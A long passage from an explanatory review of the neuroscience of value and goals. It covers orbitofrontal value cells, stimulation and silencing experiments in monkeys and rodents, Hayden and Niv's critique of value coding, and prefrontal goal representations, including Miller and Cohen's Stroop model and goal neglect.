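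The referees expressed several doubts in the *Peer Review File*, which *Nature* published with the paper. One raised the familiar problem that current can spread along fibres that merely pass through the OFC. Ballesta and colleagues could not rule this out, but they cited a mouse study by Kuwabara and colleagues, who silenced part of the OFC with light. That method doesn't act through passing fibres, and it also made choices more variable and caused erratic changes in relative value.

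The same referee denied that the results put the comparison of values in the OFC. The referee argued that if cells there held the value of the earlier offer while the monkey looked at the later one, the current should have affected both values alike and produced little bias, but the bias remained just as strong. Ballesta and colleagues replied that offer value cells do not keep firing between the offers, and that the earlier value may persist in the connections between neurons or in another region. They also softened their claim. A later study, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, reported that weak stimulation disrupted the comparison and left the offer values unchanged. This supports their position, though it is somewhat at odds with the earlier finding that weak current raises those values.

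Another referee suggested that the monkey might also have chosen juices with wide ranges most often, so a confused animal could simply be falling back on its usual pick. Range and choice frequency were strongly correlated. But when Ballesta and colleagues looked only at 31 sessions in which the monkeys had split their choices about evenly, the effect of range remained and was, if anything, larger, which answers the worry fairly well. The referee also asked how cells' responses could level off, as the account of high current requires, and yet be linear in value, as range adaptation requires. Ballesta and colleagues called their own answer partial at best.

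### Amygdala cells and the continuity axiom

The amygdala, a group of nuclei deep in the temporal lobe, also has such signals. According to *Neuronal activity in the primate amygdala during economic choice*, one part of it contains the same groups of cells as the OFC, with a larger share of chosen value cells. The amygdala cells fire throughout the trial and most strongly after the juice arrives, while OFC cells fire most just after the offers appear.

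Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, asked whether amygdala signals obey the continuity axiom, a formal rule from choice theory. Suppose that someone prefers A to B and B to C. Under the axiom, there is exactly one probability p, between 0 and 1, at which she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise (pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B). A person who refused every gamble with any chance of death, however small the chance and however large the prize, would violate the axiom, because for her no such p exists. If the axiom holds and preferences are complete and transitive, the choices can be described by a numerical scale of value on which no option is infinitely better than another.

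Suppose a monkey chooses between a safe 0.4 ml of juice (B) and a gamble that gives 0.6 ml (A) with probability p and 0.05 ml (C) otherwise. The gamble gives 0.4 ml on average when p is about 0.64. A monkey that is indifferent between the two options when p is only 0.5 is risk-seeking, and 0.5 measures how much it values B relative to A and C. Both monkeys were risk-seeking in this sense, and both shifted smoothly from the safe option to the gamble as p increased.

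Grabenhorst and colleagues defined a neuron's indifference point as the probability at which it fires equally for the gamble and the fixed option, so that it could be compared with the monkey's own indifference point. They recorded 233 amygdala neurons during choices. While the monkey viewed the first option, 28 neurons responded to both the size and the probability of the reward, and in 16 of those 28 the neuron's indifference point correlated with the monkey's. The neural and behavioral indifference points differed by less than 0.01 on average across 170 comparisons.

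The average looks better than the individual measurements, which had a standard deviation of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 16 cells were about 7% of those recorded. Grabenhorst and colleagues acknowledge that any cell that fires more for larger rewards and for likelier ones will satisfy the axiom to some extent, so the argument that these cells track subjective value depends on the match with each animal's own preferences. In a separate task without choices, where they recorded 156 cells, the average response was higher to whichever the monkey preferred, a gamble or a safe reward, and equal when it preferred neither. Swapping one monkey's safe options for the other's made the match worse.

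Expected utility theory and its main rival, prospect theory, both include the axiom, and one monkey's choices fitted prospect theory better. The finding therefore supports the idea that these cells encode value on a single scale, but it doesn't show which theory of choice is right. The experiment did not involve stimulating or silencing the cells, so it also doesn't show that the monkeys rely on them.

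### The evidence in people

Human studies mostly concern the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the PFC, which overlaps with the inner OFC. Researchers commonly ask hungry volunteers in a scanner how much they would pay for various snacks. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* reports that activity in this region reflects the price a person is willing to pay. In 2013 Bartra, McGuire and Kable pooled 206 imaging studies and found that activity there and in the lower part of the striatum rises with subjective value, both during decisions and when people receive the outcome, for money as well as for things like food. But a scanner measures an average across many cells at each point, and that average could rise with value even if no cell resembled the offer value cells of a monkey.

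Electrodes inside the skull record closer to the neurons. In 2020 Lopez-Persem, Bastin and colleagues reported recordings from 36 people with epilepsy, whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to locate their seizures. The patients rated how much they liked various items. Fast electrical activity increased with the ratings in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lateral OFC and several other regions, including the hippocampus. The researchers could estimate the ratings from this activity even when the patients were doing a task unrelated to liking. However, these signals also come from many cells at once, and the patients were rating items rather than choosing between them.

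The only causal evidence from humans here comes from people with brain damage. Fellows and Farah (2007) showed pairs of items to 21 people with frontal lobe damage and 19 healthy people and asked which item they preferred in each pair. Those with ventromedial damage contradicted themselves significantly more often, choosing A over B and B over C, but C over A. Those with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe performed normally. Camille and colleagues (2011) found a similar result using bundles of goods and a stricter economic test of consistency.

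The patients could still choose, and most of their choices made sense. In terms of the juice curve, the damage seems to have reduced a₁, making choices near the point of indifference noisier. This would be expected if the region held a value code that other regions could partly replace, but also if it steadied preferences in some other way, such as by directing attention to the same features of an item each time.

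### How the value code does on the five conditions

Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) clearly carries information about value. The firing of neurons there follows value when position, eye movement, kind of juice and amount all vary, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanations. Critics have proposed less obvious ones and dispute whether value is the right description of the signal at all.

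If a neuron's firing rate is linear in value, a weight and a constant are enough to recover the value from the rate, at least within a session. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* (Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues, 2020) reports recordings from monkeys that weighed costs against benefits. Different weighted combinations of the same cells' activity separated the value of an offer from the monkey's choice.

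The stimulation experiment is among the strongest evidence in this field that the brain uses the signal. It tested a specific prediction about the direction of the bias, and the prediction was correct in both monkeys. The evidence in people is much weaker because damage to a region removes far more than one signal.

The code does worse on the condition that it stay constant across situations. Menu invariance helps, but the neurons also adapt to the range of values on offer. If a readout is fitted while offers range from zero to four drops and then applied after they have ranged up to eight, it will decode eight drops as four, because the slope of the neurons' response has halved. Their responses change more drastically when the juices are replaced. A report from WashU Medicine on work by Xie and Padoa-Schioppa describes monkeys that chose between grape and apple juice, and later between kiwi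 punch and peach. The same neurons that had tracked the value of the grape juice went on to track the value of the kiwi punch, so no cells are dedicated to grape juice. A defender can reply that the rest of the circuit evidently compensates, since preferences survive the change of range. But then the mechanism that reads the code must itself adapt, and the condition requires fixed weights.

Nobody has yet shown that an experimenter can change one value in the OFC without changing others. Ballesta and colleagues raised the values of both juices at once and relied on the increases being unequal. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2021), monkeys drank their fill of rewards that lose their appeal at different rates, and OFC responses followed the drop in value of each. So the signals for different rewards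 can change separately, but in that study the monkey's thirst and appetite caused the change. A direct test would excite only the cells that currently follow juice A and check that the value of juice B doesn't change. An electrode can't excite them selectively because the two kinds of cell lie side by side.

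## Whether the brain computes values at all

Even if an electrode could excite only the cells that follow juice A, and this made the monkey choose A more often, a critic could still doubt that the cells encode value, because drawing the monkey's attention to A might have the same effect. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, go further and suggest that in many choices the brain computes no values at all, in the OFC or anywhere else. They argue that the evidence for value cells doesn't meet a strict definition of value, and describe other ways an animal could choose.

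### What would count as a value

Hayden and Niv define a value as a single number for how much an item is worth, on a scale that covers things as different as an orange, a nap and a car. Because the number belongs to the item itself, it stays the same whatever the alternatives are. The difference between two values shows how much more one item is worth, as well as which is worth more. Steady preferences don't prove that such numbers exist. Someone who follows a rule of thumb may have preferences that are steady but not transitive, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of numbers fits those. Even when numbers do fit, the chooser may only be acting as if it used them.

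A defender could answer that this asks too much, since a brain needs only a ranking to choose. Hayden and Niv reply that they know of no model of the neural basis of choice that uses only a ranking, and that even a ranking shouldn't change with the alternatives. A better defense is that people can say how much they like a single painting. Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021) point out in *Bridging across functional models* that such a rating requires a position on a scale, which a preference for one thing over another doesn't provide. However, different ways of measuring the same person's values often give different answers. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied these discrepancies and proposed that people construct a preference when asked for one, instead of looking up a stored value. This is compatible with a value code if the brain produces the code on the spot.

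### Why following value may not be encoding it

Experimenters infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices tends to correlate with value. Better options attract attention, arouse the animal and make its movements more vigorous, and all of these affect activity in the regions known for value signals. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad ruled out some alternatives, such as the position of the offer and the direction of the eye movement. But experimenters cannot fully control an animal's covert attention, which can shift without eye movements.

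The cells might also encode which option is present rather than how much it is worth. If an experiment has only three options and the strength of each cell's responses to them follows a random order, about a third of the cells would appear to track value, because two of the six possible orders run from worst to best or from best to worst. Hayden and Niv raise this concern about an experiment by Rich and Wallis (2016), in which a computer program could tell from a monkey's OFC activity which of four amounts of juice was on offer. The program could have done this even if the activity only labeled the four amounts and didn't place them on a scale. The concern applies less to the juice-choice experiments, which use more offers. Chosen value cells also respond alike to different juices in amounts that the monkey finds equally good, and arbitrary labels wouldn't explain that.

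Hayden and Niv also doubt that the code belongs to the option itself. Tremblay and Schultz (1999) found that OFC neurons responded weakly to reward B when the alternative was the better reward A, and strongly when it was the worse reward C. Defenders of value coding attribute this to range adaptation. Hayden and Niv find it simpler to say that the cells signal a relative preference. In that case the signal is already the result of a comparison, and the values compared must come from somewhere else. Defenders can cite offer value cells, whose response to an option does not depend on which alternative is offered with it. Hayden and Niv acknowledge such findings but count more studies on the other side.

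Their most general objection would apply even to a cell whose firing followed choices perfectly. To show that the cell encodes value and not preference, an experimenter would need a case where value and preference differ. Experimenters can change what people choose without changing the reward, for instance by repeatedly directing attention to one option, and OFC activity changes along with the choices. A defender of value coding can say that the option's subjective value has gone up, since subjective value is whatever the choices reveal. But if every change of preference counts as a change of value, then the claim that animals choose what they value most can't be wrong, and it explains very little.

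### Choosing without a scale

A person looking for a flat can decide without scoring each flat. She can take the cheapest, or the one that is best on the most features. In the priority heuristic, the chooser compares the options on one feature, stops if that is enough to decide, and otherwise moves on to the next. When psychologists let people uncover information piece by piece, participants tend to compare all the options on one feature before turning to another, which fits these rules better than adding up a score for each option.

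Rules of this kind also fit people's behavior in a puzzle that helped to create the idea of subjective value. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays 2ⁿ⁻¹ dollars if that happens on toss n. The chance of this is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible n adds half a dollar to the average winnings, and the total is infinite. Yet people won't pay even 10 dollars to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli explained this by supposing that the subjective value of money grows more slowly than its amount. According to Hayden and Niv, a value curve that levels off fast enough to explain the low bids would fail to explain other choices, and heuristics fit the bids better.

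An animal can also learn what to do without learning what anything is worth. In one common learning model, a component called the actor strengthens actions that turn out better than expected. If four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always picks one of the best actions, but you can't tell from its strengths that the fourth action is just as good, or that the second is better than the first. People sometimes behave as if they had learned this way. Palminteri and colleagues (2015) had volunteers learn which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought losses less often. When the volunteers later chose between the worse rewarding option and the better losing option, they tended to take the losing one.

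Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, reports Padoa-Schioppa's answer that values in learning theory have nothing to do with values in economic choice, because his monkeys have stopped learning by the time he records from them. This is only partly convincing, since a monkey that has stopped learning could be relying on what an actor learned earlier. Consistent exchange rates are better evidence for a common value scale. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) had rats choose between different numbers of flavoured food pellets, and found that the rats' exchange rates were roughly consistent from one pair of flavours to another. We wouldn't expect this consistency if the rats had a separate rule for each pair, such as "take bacon unless there is twice as much banana". However, it doesn't show where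 in the brain the scale is.

### Comparing sweetness with sweetness

Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, looked for signs that orbitofrontal neurons compare options one attribute at a time. Two monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability of delivery. Each drink was shown as a pair of bars. The left bar's height gave the sweetness, from 25 to 125 millimoles of sugar per litre, and the right bar's gave the probability, from 30% to 70%. The colour of a bar indicated whether taller meant more or less. The monkeys looked around the screen freely while a camera tracked their eyes, and chose by looking at a drink and letting go of a touch-sensitive bar.

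The colours made it possible to tell from the monkeys' mistakes what they were comparing. Two bars are harder to compare or combine when taller means better for one and worse for the other. When one drink was better in both sweetness and probability, the monkeys made more mistakes if the two sweetness bars followed opposite rules and the two probability bars did too. Opposite rules for the sweetness and probability bars of a single drink made no difference. So the monkeys seem to have compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability, at least in part.

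Perkins and Rich recorded 322 OFC neurons during these choices. At any moment, about 10% changed their firing in the same direction with the sweetness and the probability of the chosen drink, as expected if they encoded its integrated value. Another 20–30% followed only one attribute, usually of the chosen drink. Almost none followed both attributes of the rejected drink, though some should if the OFC compared the two drinks' total values.

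Signs of comparison appeared once the researchers took the monkeys' gaze into account. About 200 milliseconds after a monkey looked at a sweetness bar, neurons tended to fire faster the sweeter that drink was, and more slowly the sweeter the other drink was. When the monkey looked at the other sweetness bar, the two effects reversed. The neurons that responded most strongly to the bar in view were also the most strongly suppressed by the other bar, with a correlation of −0.47 for sweetness and −0.86 for probability. The effect involved a minority of cells, with no more than about 10% passing the statistical threshold for any one attribute at a time, but simulated neurons whose firing did not depend on gaze passed it less than 1.5% of the time.

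Comparing attributes doesn't remove the need for a common scale, as a little algebra shows. The monkeys' choices fitted a model in which a drink's worth is a weighted sum of its sweetness s and its probability p, so that the difference between drinks A and B is

(wₛs_A + wₚp_A) − (wₛs_B + wₚp_B) = wₛ(s_A − s_B) + wₚ(p_A − p_B).

On the left, the brain values each drink and then compares the values. On the right, it compares the attributes and then combines the differences. Both methods always give the same choice, so choices alone can't show which one the brain uses. But the right-hand side still contains the weights wₛ and wₚ, which fix how much sweetness is worth a given gain in probability. A flat-hunter who counts wins doesn't need weights. With only two attributes, though, counting wins produces a tie whenever each drink is better in one respect, and the monkeys traded one attribute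 against the other, so something in their brains must have set how much each attribute counted.

Integrated value might also be spread across cells that each follow only one attribute, because a weighted sum of the responses of a sweetness cell and a probability cell would give that value, just as the thermostat's two registers together give its set point. This would be a distributed value code if some later stage used the sum. But if a cell's response to one drink's sweetness changes sign whenever the monkey looks at the other drink, no readout with fixed weights can recover the first drink's value from that cell, so its activity does not meet the condition that a code stay constant across situations.

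The display probably favoured the result. In the juice-choice task, colour and number belong to the same group of squares, so a monkey can't easily look at one without the other. Separate bars make it easy to look from one option's sweetness to the other's. Perkins and Rich discuss an earlier experiment in which monkeys saw one attribute at a time. When the two attributes of a single option came first, the OFC responses to them were positively related, as integration requires. When the same attribute of both options came first, the responses resembled those in the new study. Perkins and Rich suggest that cells combine attributes before a choice only while information about the other option is missing, and that the combined signal then estimates the expected outcome. They also allow that choosing between options with no attributes in common, such as a coffee and a walk in the park, may require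 integrated values. They see stronger evidence for comparing such values in the ventromedial PFC than in the OFC. Their results therefore show that the OFC can take part in a choice without integrating the attributes first, but not that it never integrates them.

### A map of the task

If the OFC doesn't mainly represent value, there must be another reason why so many of its cells follow value. The leading alternative is that the OFC represents the state of the task, meaning where the animal is in a sequence of situations and what could happen next. Barack gives the example of a pedestrian waiting on the south pavement to cross a road, which is one state. If she crosses, she reaches the north pavement with probability 0.6 and the hospital with probability 0.4. If she waits, she stays where she is. A brain with a map of these states and the possible moves between them can work out how good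 each action is, so value is one of several things it can get from the map.

The theory predicts that OFC activity should distinguish situations that look alike and are equally good but come at different points in a task. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, describe a test in which rats smelled two alternating sequences of odours. At some positions the odour and the reward were the same in both sequences, so a rat could tell which sequence it was in only by remembering earlier odours. The researchers could still identify the sequence from OFC activity. Zhou and colleagues also report an experiment in which rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, and one of the cues later came to predict food. Rats whose OFC was switched off during the first stage could not use the link between the cues later. That stage involved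 no reward, so it is hard to see what a value signal could have contributed.

The theory that the OFC represents task states may not identify anything special about the OFC, because the hippocampus and the anterior cingulate cortex also seem to represent them. Barack also describes experiments by Baxter and colleagues in which monkeys had to choose pictures from one group four times in a row to earn a reward, then switch to another group. No cue indicated which stage they were in. Monkeys with extensive OFC damage did as well as healthy ones, although the task appears to require the kind of hidden state that the OFC is supposed to represent.

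Task-state theorists have used the map to explain why OFC damage makes animals slow to adjust when the rewarded and unrewarded options swap places. On their account, a damaged animal treats the new situation as the old one and has to unlearn what it knew. But Barack also cites more recent lesion studies in which OFC damage caused no such problem, so the slowness may have been an effect of older, less precise surgery. Defenders of the theory can still argue that the OFC sets up or updates the values of states that other regions represent, which would keep value in the OFC but in a more limited role.

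### Switching the region off

The two theories differ on what should happen when an experimenter silences the OFC during a simple, familiar choice. If the OFC computes the values that decide such choices, silencing it should disrupt them. Gardner and colleagues tested this in six rats. They used a virus to make neurons in the medial OFC fall silent under green light, and shone the light on half of the trials, from the start of the trial until the rat touched one of two screens to choose its pellets. On average the rats were indifferent between one pellet of the preferred flavour and about 1.65 of the other, whether the light was on or off. The steepness of the choice curves and the consistency of the exchange rates didn't change either. The experiment could have detected a shift of about a tenth in the rats' preferences, so a smaller effect remains possible.

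This result means little unless the light silenced the neurons. The journal at first rejected the paper because the referees thought testing had started only two or three weeks after the injection, before the virus could have taken full effect. Gardner and colleagues explained that at least seven weeks had passed. The light reduced firing in brain slices from some of the rats, and it made four other rats give up sooner on a task in which each new pellet required more lever presses. The same laboratory had earlier silenced the lateral OFC in rats. That also had no effect on choices between pellets, but it did stop the rats from adjusting to a food that had lost its appeal.

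Silencing did disrupt choices in the mouse study by Kuwabara and colleagues mentioned in the previous section. They used blue light to silence the lateral orbital area, which they think corresponds to the region where monkeys have value cells. Five of the seven mice also relied more on simple habits, such as favouring one side. The light had no such effect in three mice without the light-sensitive protein. Among five mice with injections confined mainly to the target area, those with more affected tissue there had larger deficits.

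A difference in region would explain the null result in the medial OFC but not the one in the lateral OFC. Species alone is also an unlikely explanation, because the mouse results resembled the monkey results, which would leave rats as the exception. The monkey evidence differs in kind, because it comes from electrical stimulation. Current that adds false activity could disturb a choice that the animal could still make with the region silent.

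Zhou and colleagues favour an explanation based on practice. When they silenced the lateral OFC in the first session with a new pair of pellets, the rats had trouble settling on a preference, even though they had eaten both flavours many times. Silencing made no difference after the rats had experienced the pair. That would fit a region that works out how two goods compare and then leaves the practised choice to other circuits. Practice explains the mouse results less well, because the mice seem to have chosen between water and sugar water for about 18 sessions each on average, so the pair was hardly new to them.

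The method of silencing also differed. Kuwabara and colleagues excited inhibitory cells, which can shut a region down more completely than suppressing its output cells. A fair test would use one method in both species and give the animals the same amount of practice. Even then, a null result in the OFC wouldn't support Hayden and Niv's broader claim. Gardner's rats kept consistent exchange rates while their OFC was silenced, so whatever produces those rates was still working, perhaps in several regions.

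### Value as an output

Pessiglione and Daunizeau think much of the disagreement comes from treating value as an input to the OFC. A brain region can usefully encode the speed of a moving dot because the dot is out in the world, but no sense organ detects subjective value. If the OFC received value from another region, that region would already have computed it, so they propose that the OFC computes value from other information.

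Their model is an artificial network with two layers. Cells in the input layer respond to features of an item, such as the colour or sugar content of a fruit. Cells in the integration layer combine these features, and a neuron further along recovers the value as a weighted sum of their activity. Recordings from both layers together will include cells that identify the item and cells that track its value. The model therefore accounts for the evidence for task states, since a position in a task is just a set of features. It also explains why some OFC cells fire faster and others more slowly as value rises, while brain scans usually show an overall increase in activity. In simulations that matched the weak positive correlation in human scans, between 49.8% and 65.6% of the cells fired faster as value rose, compared with 53.8% in earlier recordings from monkeys.

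To handle choices, Pessiglione and Daunizeau added connections that let the network hold the values of both the previous option and the current one. When they then deleted part of the integration layer, the network gave the same item different values depending on whether it came first or second. Its preferences became intransitive, as they sometimes are in patients with ventromedial damage. This fits the patients well, but Gardner and colleagues found no such inconsistency when they silenced the medial OFC in rats. Pessiglione and Daunizeau also designed their simulation with the known results in mind, so its agreement with those results is weaker evidence than a successful new prediction would be.

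It is unclear whether the brain computes values when a task doesn't require them. Some scanning studies have found value signals while people judged something unrelated, such as the age of a painting, but others have looked for such automatic signals and not found them. Pessiglione and Daunizeau suspect that the brain automatically values some things, such as fruit or faces, and values others only when a task calls for it.

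### No value code, or one for special occasions

Hayden and Niv concede that the brain may be able to calculate values when it needs to. This makes their position hard to test, because a brain with no value code and a brain that computes values only on demand would both choose between familiar options without computing values. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to create a choice in which the animal needs a value, then look for a signal that behaves like a quantity.

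They propose a test for the signal. If cells encode value, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should produce the same pattern of activity as one offer of 0.10 ml, even when the animal has never seen the two together. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had done this. Cells that track the volume of juice would also pass this test, so a mixed offer would be better. If one drop of juice A is worth three drops of juice B to a monkey, and its choices show that the two values add, then one drop of each should be worth four drops of B. Cells that encode value should then respond to the mixture as they do to four drops of B, although it contains only two drops.

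The experimenter would run this test twice with the same cells, once with offers the monkey has practised for weeks and once with new mixtures. If the brain always computes values, the responses should match both times. If it computes them only when needed, the responses should match only for the new mixtures, and silencing the cells should disrupt only the new choices. If there is no value code, the responses should not match either time, even though the monkey treats the mixture and the four drops as equally good. To support that last conclusion, the experimenter would also have to record from the amygdala and the ventromedial PFC, because a code missing from the OFC might be there. The rats that needed their OFC only for new pairs of pellets fit the idea of a code computed on demand, but nobody can tell from their choices whether the region supplied values or a map of how the pellets were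 related.

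## How the prefrontal cortex holds a goal in mind

A goal is an outcome that someone acts to bring about, and its value is how much that outcome is worth to her. The activity of a chosen value cell doesn't indicate which juice a monkey is after. A goal signal would have to indicate that, but it wouldn't have to indicate how much the juice is worth. The woman at her desk may want a coffee badly on Monday and only mildly on Tuesday, but her goal is the same on both days. So even if Hayden and Niv are right that the brain often chooses without computing values, it could still represent goals explicitly. According to *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, some PFC neurons encode a goal or the rules for reaching it, while others, in the OFC and nearby medial areas, respond to how motivating a cue is.

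A goal also differs from the movement that achieves it. *Cortico-basal ganglia networks subserving goal-directed behavior mediated by conditional visuo-goal association* gives the example of a red traffic light, where a cyclist squeezes a lever and a driver presses a pedal, both with the goal of stopping. A signal that represents a goal should therefore stay the same when only the movement changes.

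### Miller and Cohen's theory

Miller and Cohen (2001), in *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*, argue that neurons in the prefrontal cortex (PFC) maintain a pattern of activity that represents a goal and the means to achieve it. This activity sends extra excitation to other brain areas, which helps the pathways that serve the goal override stronger competitors. For example, a visitor to England who habitually looks left before crossing a road can look right as long as she keeps in mind where she is. When the PFC activity fades, she is likely to look left again.

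Their main example is the Stroop task, in which a volunteer might see the word GREEN in red ink and have to name the ink colour. People have had far more practice reading words than naming colours, so the word interferes, and patients with frontal damage find the task especially hard. In 1990 Cohen and colleagues modelled the task as a network with two pathways, one for the ink and one for the word. Each runs through intermediate units to the answers "red" and "green", and the word pathway has stronger connections. Two control units represent the PFC's contribution, one exciting the whole ink pathway and the other the whole word pathway.

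A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let the activity of each intermediate unit be f(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is its total input, and let x start at −4 so that a unit is almost silent by itself. Red ink adds 2 to the "red" unit in the ink pathway, and the word GREEN adds 3 to the "green" unit in the word pathway. The support for each answer is the sum of its two units. With both control units off, the totals are

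"red": f(−2) + f(−4) = 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14
"green": f(−4) + f(−1) = 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29

and the model reads the word. The control unit for ink adds 4 to both units in the ink pathway, which changes the totals to

"red": f(2) + f(−4) = 0.88 + 0.02 = 0.90
"green": f(0) + f(−1) = 0.50 + 0.27 = 0.77

and the model names the ink. The control unit gives "red" and "green" the same boost, so it contains no information about the right answer. It only makes the ink count for more. Miller and Cohen compare the PFC to a railway switch operator, who determines which track the trains take.

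This mechanism lets a person change goals quickly, because she only has to activate a different pattern in the prefrontal cortex (PFC), without changing any connections. It also explains why patients with frontal damage can learn to sort cards by a rule such as colour but can't adapt when the rule changes. Practice strengthens the useful pathway until it works without the PFC, so a habit may not need a goal there.

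If the theory is right, a goal in the PFC carries information that other areas use, and one goal can replace another without disturbing the rest of the system. Miller and Cohen call the same kind of activity a goal, a rule or an attentional template, depending on what it influences. But the control unit in the Stroop model stands for an instruction, "name the ink". The model shows how an instruction could govern behaviour, but not how the brain represents an outcome such as having a coffee.

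### Goals on a screen and in a maze

In *Representation of Immediate and Final Behavioral Goals in the Monkey Prefrontal Cortex* (2005), Saito and colleagues trained monkeys to move a cursor through a maze on a screen, using controls for each arm. The monkeys saw the final square, then waited before making the first of three moves. During the wait, some neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex fired according to the square the monkey meant to reach first, and others according to the final square. Neither group's firing reflected the arm movements.

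*Increased Firing Irregularity as an Emergent Property of Neural-State Transition* describes how experimenters can separate the cursor's destination from the arm movement in this task. The monkey moves the cursor by turning one forearm inward or outward, and the experimenters change which turn produces which direction after every block of 48 trials. A cell that keeps following the cursor's destination across these changes can't simply be preparing a particular arm movement. In related work, Mushiake and colleagues found that only 9% of PFC neurons reflected the intended arm movements during preparation, according to Medical Xpress' *The Brain's Executive Is An 'Event Planner'* (2006). Activity in the primary motor cortex mainly reflected these movements, according to *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*.

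This is good evidence for a goal signal separate from movement. Nothing marked the first square, so the cells for immediate goals can't just be storing where a marker appeared, although the cells for the final square might be. The code may change during a trial, however. *Representational Switching by Dynamical Reorganization of Attractor Structure in a Network Model* shows a PFC neuron that first follows the position of the goal and later, in the same trial, the direction of the action. A readout with fixed weights would not distinguish the two.

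*A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure* (El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues, 2024) examines how the brain keeps track of several goals in a row. Mice learned to collect water at four places in a grid of nine, always in the same order, and then to start again at the first. The places changed from task to task. Experienced mice often went straight from the fourth place back to the first on their first round of a new task, although they had never made that trip in that layout. Because every place gave the same water, a signal for reward size could not have guided a mouse to the next place.

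In recordings from seven mice, 74% of neurons in the medial frontal cortex changed their firing with progress towards the next reward. A cell might fire halfway to every goal, whether the trip was long or short. Such a cell carries no information about which goal the mouse is approaching, though it is easily mistaken for a goal cell.

That information seems to come from a subset of the cells, which fire at a fixed point in the loop after a particular event. One neuron fired when the mouse got water at location 6, and another fired roughly three-quarters of a loop later, wherever the mouse was. El-Gaby and colleagues propose that a visit to location 6 starts a wave of activity through a group of such cells. The wave advances with each reward and returns to its starting point after four rewards, when it biases the mouse to return to location 6. Other groups do the same for other locations,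 so the firing at any moment contains the whole upcoming route, and no separate signal explicitly encodes how far the mouse has got through the sequence.

The data fit this scheme only partly. When the researchers lined up the cells' activity with their preferred events, 39% of the cells that distinguished the four stages of the loop kept their place in a new task, against 25% expected by chance. Activity in these cells also predicted visits to particular locations, sometimes tens of seconds ahead, even after the researchers accounted for the mouse's choices on the previous ten rounds. The researchers did not silence or stimulate the cells, so the mice may have found their way by some other means.

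### Goals that don't lead to action, and actions without a goal

People can sometimes state a rule but make no attempt to follow it, a failure that John Duncan and colleagues called goal neglect. *Binet's Error* describes the usual test. Pairs of letters and digits flash up rapidly, and the participant has to read out only the letters on the right, then change sides when a certain cue appears. Many participants fail to follow some of the instructions, even though the experimenters check that they understand and remember them. *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities* reports that they can state the instructions both before and after the task. Goal neglect is typical of major frontal damage, but *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* notes that it also occurs in the general population.

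Duncan's explanation is that the instructions have to enter a "task model" of limited capacity, and some are left out when there are too many. This fits Miller and Cohen's theory, in which a rule in long-term memory has no influence until it becomes active. The participant's behavior also complicates the condition that a system must use a representation, because she uses the instruction to answer the experimenter's questions but not to decide when to change sides. On the dispositional account of desire, it is unclear whether she wants to follow the neglected rule, though she would probably say that she does.

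In a milder, familiar version, someone sits down at a computer to pay the bills and ends up answering e-mail, an example from *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour*. Something in view triggers a more practised activity, which replaces the intended one.

After some frontal damage this happens much more drastically. In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described utilization behaviour, in which patients feel compelled to use whatever objects are in front of them. A patient might pick up a comb from the doctor's desk and comb his hair with it. Miller and Cohen's theory predicts something like this, because without a bias from the PFC the strongest pathway should control behaviour. The patients' actions are skilled and complete, which suggests that the brain can organize the use of an object without a goal set beforehand.

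But *Utilization Behavior* reports that the patient notices no mismatch between his actions and his intentions and says he wanted to do what he did. Perhaps the sight of the comb gave him a real desire to use it, or perhaps he made up the desire afterwards to explain the action. His behaviour alone doesn't show which. In goal neglect, goals fail to produce actions, while in utilization behaviour, actions seem to occur without goals. This isn't a double dissociation, because both follow frontal damage and researchers still disagree about which damage causes utilization behaviour. Together, though, the two conditions suggest that holding a goal and carrying out an action are separable processes.

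### Failing to find the goal

Böhm and Lee, in *Canonical goal-selective representations are absent from prefrontal cortex*, pointed out that most rodent experiments don't separate a goal from a planned movement. In a T-shaped maze, a rat that remembers "left arm" may only be remembering to turn left. They built a maze with three goals, three starting points and three routes. On each trial, lights guided the rat to one goal for a small reward. The rat then went back to the centre, searched for the right starting port, and held its nose there for about three seconds. One route then opened, and the rat had to reach the same goal again without the lights. Three rats succeeded on about 77% of trials, compared with 33% expected by chance.

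During the three-second wait, the rats had to remember the goal but could not yet know which way they would have to run. Böhm and Lee recorded from 68 to 97 suitable neurons at once in each rat's medial PFC and tried to read out the remembered goal from firing rates, sequences of firing, the timing of spikes relative to brain rhythms, and the way pairs of cells fired together. Every method failed, although firing rates easily revealed which port the rat was at. The methods also failed after the maze was rotated by 60 degrees, which forced the rats to relearn the layout.

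At other points in the trial, the researchers could decode the goal from neural activity, but they could decode it about as well from the position of two lights on the rat's head. The neurons may therefore have reflected only the rat's posture or position. This casts doubt on earlier reports of goal signals from tasks where posture could vary.

The researchers could have missed a weak signal because they had only 62 to 110 correct trials per rat, though they argue that their data would have revealed effects of the size reported in simpler tasks. They also did not show that the rats needed their medial PFC for this task, so another brain area could have held the goal.

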